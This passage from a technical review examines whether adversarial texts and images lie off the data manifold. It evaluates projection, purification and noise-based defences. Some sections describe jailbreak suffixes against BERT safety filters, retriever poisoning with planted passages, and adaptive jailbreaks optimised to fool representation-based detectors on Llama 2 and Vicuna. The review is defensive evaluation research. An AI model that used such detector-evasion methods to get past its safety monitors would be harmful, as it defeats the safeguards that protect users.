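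SMAAT takes little compute for encoders because the gradient passes through only the classifier. The researchers report training about three times faster than standard adversarial training. In the abstract they write of "cutting GPU time by 25–33%", but a threefold speed-up would cut it *to* about a third.

They also applied the method to safety filters, which are small classifiers that flag harmful prompts, and to a retriever, which finds relevant passages for a question. On one set of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes, the method raised the share that a BERT filter caught from 0% to 100%. On another set, the share rose only from 26.4% to 51.6%, barely better than the 48.5% with FreeLB++. In the retriever test, an attacker planted ten passages in the collection. The share of questions with no planted passage in the top ten results rose from 46.0% to 99.5%, while the retriever's recall on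 the clean collection fell slightly, from 36.4% to 34.9%.

### What retraining the classifier changes

A simpler account of SMAAT's success with BERT doesn't involve the manifold at all. Suppose there are two labels and the classifier is linear. Let $w$ be the difference between its two rows of weights, so that a positive review with CLS vector $c$ gets the right label if $w \cdot c > 0$. If the limit on the perturbation applies to its straight-line length, the worst case is

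$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} w \cdot (c + \delta) = w \cdot c - \epsilon\|w\|_2.$$

The vector's distance from the decision boundary is $w \cdot c / \|w\|_2$, so training pushes the boundary at least $\epsilon$ away from each clean vector where possible. A word-substitution attack must then move the vector farther to cross it. This would be real robustness and would also correct the kind of tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described.

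Every worst-case $\delta$ in this calculation points along $w$, the direction that separates the two labels. Clean vectors probably vary a lot in that direction, so the perturbations used in training may stay close to the principal directions, even though texts attacked with TextFooler move away from them. The layer measurements can't show whether this is true, because they were made on altered texts rather than the altered vectors used in training.

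The apparent gains could also overstate the real improvement. Once the training vectors are more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary, the loss keeps falling if $w$ grows longer. This leaves every predicted label unchanged but makes the classifier extremely confident, and attacks such as TextFooler use changes in that confidence to choose which words to replace. For example, if deleting a word lowers a review's log-odds from 5 to 3, the probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. With weights 100 times larger, the log-odds are 500 and 300, and both probabilities round to exactly 1, so the attack can no longer detect that the word matters.

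Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect deliberately. They took a version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on short film reviews, and changed only the scale of its outputs. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under the TextFooler attack and from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS. An attacker can largely remove the effect by rescaling the outputs back to ordinary confidence before searching, and they recommend this as a routine check of any defence.

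SMAAT's word-substitution results come from the standard attacks, so they need that check. Two other results suggest that overconfidence doesn't fully explain SMAAT's robustness. One is for a retriever, which ranks passages by similarity and outputs no label probabilities. The other is on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of ready-made adversarial texts that were not found by searching against the defended model. There, SMAAT raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 45.1% for BERT and from 27.5% to 39.6% for RoBERTa, while FreeLB++ reached 42.5% and 37.1%. These gains are much smaller than those in the main table, and the advantage of the last layer over the first shrinks to about 2.5 points. But the comparison is rough, because AdvGLUE covers other tasks and attacks.

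### Whether dimension explains the pattern

In the layer comparison, the attack, the data and the choice of vector also differ between kinds of model, and each of these differences could produce part of the pattern.

The choice of vector matters most in the early layers. Before BERT's first layer, the CLS vector is the same for every text, clean or adversarial. A swapped word affects it only as the layers mix the tokens. Altinisik and colleagues mention this delay to explain why the projection error in image transformers peaks slightly after the first layer. But the delay would also make BERT's error start small and grow, whatever the dimension. Averaging all the token vectors would include the swapped words from the start and might give a different result.

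Another difference is that TextFooler stops once the label flips, while PGD often keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps. An attacked image could therefore end up deep among natural images of the wrong class, which would give it a small projection error in the last layers. Ma and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since local intrinsic dimensionality separated adversarial images from clean ones only in the last few layers. Both could be right, because projection error and local intrinsic dimensionality measure different properties.

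For decoders, the manifold comes from HelpSteer prompts and the adversarial inputs are harmful requests with suffixes, so the two groups differ in subject as well as in whether they are adversarial. Harmful requests without suffixes would be an easy control for subject.

The dimension estimates raise further doubts. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) notes that a transformer's vectors have the same number of coordinates in every layer, but a convolutional network's do not. In a typical VGG-13 for CIFAR-10, the first layer outputs 65,536 numbers and the last convolutional layer 2,048, so the normalized dimension would rise 32-fold between them even if the intrinsic dimension stayed the same.

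*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that the TwoNN dimension in six language models, including GPT-2, rises through the early layers and then falls towards the last one. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* reports a similar pattern at several model sizes and from early in training, with a peak in the middle-to-deep layers and a gradual decline near the output. Altinisik and colleagues also found low dimension in the early layers of decoders, but they describe a rising trend, which doesn't match the later decline in the other two studies. The studies may have sampled different vectors.

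The six models' peak dimensions were also very low, about 19 to 22, or 1% to 3% of the coordinates. In a GPT-2 layer where the manifold is flat and has dimension 22 out of 768, a random step from it would have about 97% of its squared length off the manifold. With dimension 8, the share would be about 99%. If BERT's dimensions are similarly small, counting dimensions can hardly explain why adversarial examples lie near the manifold in one layer and far from it in another.

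A flat surface is also an imperfect approximation of a curved manifold, because an adversarial embedding can lie on the surface but far from every clean embedding, just as the centre of a circle lies in the circle's plane but far from every point on the circle. So the small errors in BERT's early layers are weak evidence that the adversarial texts are on the manifold. The large errors in its late layers are more informative, because a point far from the flat surface is also far from any clean embeddings that lie close to the surface.

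Even with perfect measurements, a correlation across layers would be weak evidence of causation, because the smaller version of BERT has only 12 layers and any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports a similar correlation across image classifiers, where more robust networks had class regions of lower dimension. Even the most robust network's class regions had a TwoNN dimension of about 150, compared with about 24 for natural images. But the dimension of a class region is a different quantity from the dimension of a network's clean embeddings. A more direct test would force one layer's dimension down during training, keep the rest of the network as similar as possible, and check whether adversarial examples move farther off the manifold at that layer.

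### What a claim about text embeddings must specify

The claim that adversarial texts have off-manifold embeddings is too vague to be true or false. It has to specify the model, including how it was fine-tuned, because BERT and Llama 2 show opposite trends, and the layer, because the result for BERT changes with depth. It also has to specify the pooling method, which turns many token vectors into one, because swapping a word changes the CLS vector mainly in later layers. The attack, including where it stops, determines which texts are measured, and the measure determines what counts as off the manifold.

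The conjecture is best supported for the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on film reviews, where the CLS vectors of reviews altered by word substitution tend to lie off the region that clean reviews fill. Nguyen and Luu found this with BERT-Attack and a generator, and Altinisik and colleagues' results with TextFooler and principal directions agree. Neither group measured averaged token vectors, which many retrieval systems use.

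## Whether projection and detection withstand attackers who know of them

If a model errs because an input has left the manifold, moving the input back should correct the error. Researchers have built defences on this idea since 2017, first for images and later for text, and most of them raise accuracy sharply against standard attacks. The practical reading of the conjecture also requires these defences to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

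### Early image defences

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) passes each image through an autoencoder trained on clean images and gives the classifier the reconstruction. Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues) replaces the image with the closest output it can find from a generative network, using gradient descent from several random starting points. PixelDefend moves each colour value to a more probable one nearby.

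A projection step followed by a classifier is a larger network. If all of it is smooth, an attacker can often follow the gradient through the whole network, and Carlini and Wagner showed within the year that MagNet was not robust. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend looked stronger because their long chains of computation gave attackers useless gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, warns that a search can fail for this reason even though adversarial examples exist. Their attack on PixelDefend cut its accuracy to 9% by computing the gradient as if the projection returned its input unchanged, which is a fair approximation when the projection changes an image only slightly. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

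Their results for Defense-GAN are more informative about the geometry. Working with MNIST digits, they searched directly among the generator's outputs for images that looked like the original digit but that the classifier mislabeled. The search always succeeded, and the images it found were just under 1.5 times as far from the originals as ordinary adversarial examples for the undefended classifier. These images are already on the generator's manifold, so a version of Defense-GAN with perfect projection would leave them unchanged and have 0% accuracy against this attack.

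The real Defense-GAN did better because its projection was imperfect. Its search often moved these images to other points, which undid the attack. A second attack that allowed for this succeeded only 45% of the time. A coarse search seemed to help Nguyen and Luu's text defence in a similar way.

The small penalty for staying on the manifold also counts against the explanatory reading, but only for this manifold. Shamir and colleagues found a 3.6-fold penalty on MNIST when they estimated the manifold with just 16 dimensions. A generator that can vary in more ways gives the attacker more options, and some of its outputs may not be natural digits.

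A simpler attack defeated detection by local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Ma and colleagues had failed to evade their own detector, but Athalye and his co-authors fooled it without taking it into account, by continuing an ordinary attack until the classifier assigned high confidence to the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, with changes half the usual size, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector classified 97% of the attacked images as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

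This counts against the practical reading, and also against the descriptive one if "off-manifold" means high LID. The high values that Ma and colleagues measured may have arisen because the attacks stopped near the decision boundary. Far-boundary attacks on text also weakened density detectors, though much less.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. To purify an image, the defender adds enough noise to mask the adversarial pattern, then has the model remove it. Nie and colleagues introduced this defence, called DiffPure, in 2022 and reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Two later evaluations with better gradients found accuracy of about 46%, and a third, in which the attacker also knew the random numbers the defence would use, found 16.8%.

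*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean one, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings the two closer. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, and visual similarity to the clean image, by a standard measure, also fell. The random noise added during purification affected the output far more than the attack did.

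When they held the noise fixed, a different effect appeared. A cloud of slightly altered copies of one image, with a radius of 1.00, came out with a radius of only 0.24. Their theory explains the shrinkage with a simple case in which the data follow a normal distribution. A denoising step of size $h$ multiplies a perturbation along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2}.$$

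With variances of 4 and 0.01 along two directions and a step size of 0.005, each step multiplies a perturbation by 0.999 along the first direction and by 0.5 along the second. After ten steps, 99% of a perturbation along the first direction remains, compared with 0.1% along the second. Purification therefore removes off-manifold changes and leaves on-manifold ones almost intact.

This supports part of the practical reading, since the defence does remove changes in directions where images hardly vary. But the protection is modest. When the noise was fixed and known to the attacker instead of varying, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. Liu and Wei predicted the fixed-noise accuracy fairly well from how much the purifier shrinks perturbations and how large a change the undefended classifier tolerates, with a prediction of 27.8% for the main CIFAR-10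 model. The purifier works roughly as if the attacker's perturbation limit had been cut to a quarter, and any other preprocessing that shrank perturbations as much while preserving labels should help about as much.

Adding more noise increases the shrinkage but also erases more of the original image. *NADD* (2026) illustrates the risk with data in two clusters, centred on −1 and 1. A point from the cluster at 1 can receive so much noise that denoising moves it to the cluster at −1. The output is then natural but may have the wrong label.

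An attacker who knows the noise in advance has an unrealistic advantage, but one who doesn't can often submit the same image again. Liu and Wei measured 59.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that averages over many random draws. If each submission had an independent 59.3% chance of a correct answer, five submissions would all get correct answers only about 7% of the time. Repeated submissions of one image are not independent, so the real drop in accuracy would be smaller, but Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) agree in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once underestimates this risk.

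Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, dispute that these defences project images onto the natural manifold at all. They argue that a gradient attack effectively targets the diffusion model, steering its outputs towards an adversarial distribution. They say the defence "collapses" once the evaluation allows for randomness and resubmission.

No purifier has clearly overcome these problems since. *FlowPure* (2025) tested several purifiers against an attacker with access to the gradients of both purifier and classifier. Accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and the paper calls none of the methods practically viable in that setting. *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018) measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training, so purification has no obvious advantage over this older defence, although the two tests used different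 attacks.

These defences are still difficult to evaluate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the approximation that defeated PixelDefend works poorly against diffusion models, because these models noticeably change even clean images. A test that relies on the approximation can therefore make a defence look too strong. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes randomness from its purifier and lets the attacker know the random seed, which makes its test stricter in one respect, but it still uses that approximation for the gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) instead computes exact gradients, and describes purification defences as particularly susceptible to attacks that use them. *Keep It Real* (2025) may offer evidence in favour of these defences, as it examines whether realistic reconstructions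 themselves make a classifier more robust.

### Robustness from projecting text embeddings

Nguyen and Luu compared their projection method, TMD, with three other defences. DNE trains the classifier on mixtures of a word's vector with those of its synonyms. SAFER classifies many copies of a text with random synonyms swapped in and combines the answers. ASCC also trains on mixtures of synonyms, but it was never the best defence. The table gives the average accuracy under attacks with PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, each on 1,000 texts.

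| Model and texts | No defence | Best rival | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 35.4% | 40.0% (DNE) | 58.4% |
| BERT, IMDB | 3.3% | 37.1% (SAFER) | 38.9% |
| BERT, Yelp | 9.0% | 36.1% (DNE) | 35.4% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 41.0% | 53.0% (DNE) | 59.7% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 1.8% | 46.8% (SAFER) | 59.6% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 22.0% | 60.6% (SAFER) | 63.6% |
| XLNet, AG News | 33.4% | 43.8% (DNE) | 59.2% |
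| XLNet, IMDB | 3.6% | 34.2% (DNE) | 28.2% |
| XLNet, Yelp | 16.4% | 49.9% (DNE) | 59.1% |

TMD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 27 comparisons. SAFER beat it by 41.4% to 38.7% for BERT on IMDB under PWWS, a lead that could be chance. DNE beat it by wider margins in the other three: 43.8% to 28.6% for BERT on Yelp under BERT-Attack, and, for XLNet on IMDB, 42.9% to 25.3% under PWWS and 26.6% to 21.3% under BERT-Attack. TMD lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But with the larger version of BERT on news items, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised accuracy under BERT-Attack only from 26.2% to 30.0%.

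These gains are large, but BERT with TMD still averaged only 39% accuracy on IMDB reviews under attack, compared with BERT's 92% or so on clean reviews. The attacks queried the defended model to find texts that it would still misclassify after projection, and they usually found one by changing at most a tenth of the words. Nguyen and Luu did not try an adaptive attack, which would take into account how TMD works.

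Dang and Ma tested MC2F on BERT with short film reviews, news items and Yelp reviews. Accuracy was 40.1% to 54.0% under BERT-Attack and TextFooler, and 61.5% to 64.3% under TextBugger, which also misspells words. This was 3.6 to 8.9 points higher than the best rival tested, a defence that keeps only the part of an embedding lying in a learned "clean" subspace. Accuracy on unattacked text stayed the same or rose slightly.

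Dang and Ma did not compare MC2F with TMD, and their results aren't comparable with Nguyen and Luu's. Under BERT-Attack, undefended BERT had 4.1% accuracy on news items in Dang and Ma's study and 39.0% in Nguyen and Luu's, so the attacks must have had very different limits. Dang and Ma used only standard attacks. MC2F corrects an embedding only if its likelihood is below a threshold, so an attacker who found a text that flips the label but whose embedding has a likelihood above the threshold would avoid the correction.

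### Robustness without a manifold

A rise in accuracy under attack is weak evidence that attacked texts had left the manifold, because projection can also help in other ways, such as by discarding information. For example, a defence could replace every embedding with the centre of its nearest cluster. A word swap that doesn't change the nearest cluster would then leave the classifier's output and confidence unchanged, so the attacker couldn't tell which words matter. This would work even if every adversarial embedding lay on the manifold. TMD does something similar when it first assigns an embedding to one piece of the manifold.

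Projection can also help by adding randomness to the output. TMD picks its projection from new random candidates each time, so the same text can get slightly different scores. Word-substitution attacks rely on comparing scores from many queries, and this variation makes those comparisons unreliable.

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, built a defence, AdvFooler, from this effect alone. It adds a little random noise inside the model at every layer and involves no manifold, generator or retraining. An attacker measures a word's importance $I$ as the drop in the correct label's score after deleting or masking the word. If $g$ and $\tilde g$ are the gradients of that score at the noisy layer for the original and edited texts, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent noise vectors with variance $\nu$ in each coordinate, the attacker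 instead sees approximately

$$I' = I + g \cdot v_1 - \tilde g \cdot v_2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(I') = \nu\left(\|g\|^2 + \|\tilde g\|^2\right).$$

Suppose one word has an importance of 0.5 and another 0.3, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The attacker will rank the words in the wrong order about 24% of the time. An attack makes many such comparisons with a limited number of queries, so these mistakes accumulate.

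Hoang and colleagues tested AdvFooler and TMD under the same conditions. The accuracies below are averages over TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and the query counts are for TextFooler.

| Model and texts | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: TMD | Accuracy: noise | Queries: no defence | Queries: TMD | Queries: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 10.0% | 40.6% | 44.1% | 439 | 2,736 | 2,759 |
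| RoBERTa, IMDB | 8.8% | 62.8% | 58.4% | 456 | 3,477 | 3,255 |
| BERT, AG News | 39.5% | 50.7% | 51.2% | 317 | 745 | 701 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 42.2% | 55.3% | 54.3% | 336 | 767 | 717 |

Random noise gave almost the same protection as projection. It lowered clean accuracy by less than a point on IMDB and for RoBERTa on news items, and by about 1.5 points for BERT on news items. This is hard to reconcile with the view that TMD's gains show the value of returning vectors to the manifold. Random noise would, if anything, move a vector off a thin manifold, though later layers may undo some of that.

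TMD and noise also drew very similar numbers of queries. A successful defence does not necessarily use up more of an attacker's queries, since SAFER was more accurate than either on IMDB reviews with BERT (46.6%) but drew only 1,262. SAFER averages over many altered copies of the input, which should make its answers steadier. The similar counts for TMD and noise therefore suggest that both defences confuse the attacker as it searches.

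Randomness can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen and Luu's connected generator also projected by random sampling, but it gave BERT far less protection on IMDB than the version with separate pieces.

Dang and Ma tested MC2F on news items attacked with TextFooler. Accuracy was 14.7% without a defence and 53.8% with MC2F. When they left out the training term that fits the density of clean embeddings, which is meant to teach the model where clean data lie, accuracy was still 32.6%, so nearly half the gain remained. The other training terms may have conveyed some of the same information, and one of them used attacked examples.

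Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the MLMD detector, describe randomization as a way of mapping adversarial examples back to the manifold. But if adding noise counts as projection, almost any successful defence would confirm the conjecture.

A fairer test would let the attacker average repeated queries. With 25 measurements of each word in the example above, the chance of ranking the two words wrongly falls from 24% to about 0.02%. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker would recover roughly the original importance scores and that they did not test one. Randomness can also help the attacker, because the same text may be misclassified on one random draw and classified correctly on the next. The evaluator should therefore classify each final text several times. If TMD kept its advantage under both changes, randomness would no longer be a good explanation for that advantage,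 although discarded information could still explain it.

### Attacks that stay close to natural text

The most direct test would be a word-substitution attack that flips the label while keeping the embedding as close to the manifold as clean embeddings are. Nobody appears to have published one. In images, the adaptive attacks on *GeoDetect* are close to such a test, and they reduced detection by the neighbour-distance score to near chance for several models. For text, the nearest equivalent concerns jailbreaks.

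In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four existing detectors that examine a language model's internal signals. Each attack optimized a prompt both to get the model to comply and to make the detector's score look harmless. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the jailbreaks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. The paper concludes that jailbreak and benign prompts become "effectively inseparable" in single-layer representations under adaptive attack.

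That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. To fool a detector, an attacker only has to get its score past a threshold, and the two groups could still differ in many other directions. The paper itself makes this point about one detector, which defines a safe region by a set of flat boundaries and leaves the attacker plenty of freedom inside it. Training a new classifier on the adapted jailbreaks, using the same layer, would show whether the groups had become inseparable.

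At each layer, the paper's own detector, MTK, ranks 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. It then flags the new prompt if these ranks follow an unusual pattern from layer to layer. The strongest attack tried against MTK pulled a prompt's representations towards the harmless references and away from the malicious ones. MTK still caught 76% of these jailbreaks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, with false alarms on about 5% of harmless prompts.

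So it may be much harder for an input to look natural in every layer at once than in one. But MTK's ranks change abruptly, so the attack had to optimize a smoother substitute, and a better attack might succeed. LID detection also looked secure until someone found a better way to attack it. MTK's ranks also partly reflect a prompt's subject, because a harmful request will tend to lie near other harmful requests even without a jailbreak. And a jailbreak has no true label that the attacker must preserve, so these results don't replace the missing word-substitution test.

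Someone could run that test on BERT with film reviews, push the attack well past the decision boundary, and have people confirm that the reviews kept their meaning. A single success would refute the exclusive reading for text, to the extent that the chosen distance measure is reliable. Frequent success would refute the practical reading for defences based on that measure, because they would have nothing to detect or correct.

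The explanatory reading depends more on how many words an attack must change than on whether it succeeds. If an ordinary attack needed to change 4% of the words and one restricted to the manifold needed to change 5%, leaving the manifold could hardly be the main cause of the errors. If the restricted attack needed to change 15%, the explanation would look better, but any extra restriction makes an attack harder. A suitable control would reject the same share of candidate edits at random. The explanation would gain support only if the restricted attack had to change more words than this control.

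Failure would be harder to interpret. It would give the practical reading some support, and more if the search could easily move embeddings closer to the manifold when it did not also have to flip the label. But it would not prove that on-manifold adversarial texts don't exist, because a search limited to 50 substitutes per word covers a tiny part of what people could write.

The restricted attack's results affect the descriptive reading least, because that reading concerns where adversarial texts usually lie. Even if the restricted attack always worked, texts from TextFooler and BERT-Attack would still lie where they do now. But their distance from the manifold would then be evidence about those two search methods, and much weaker evidence about adversarial texts in general.
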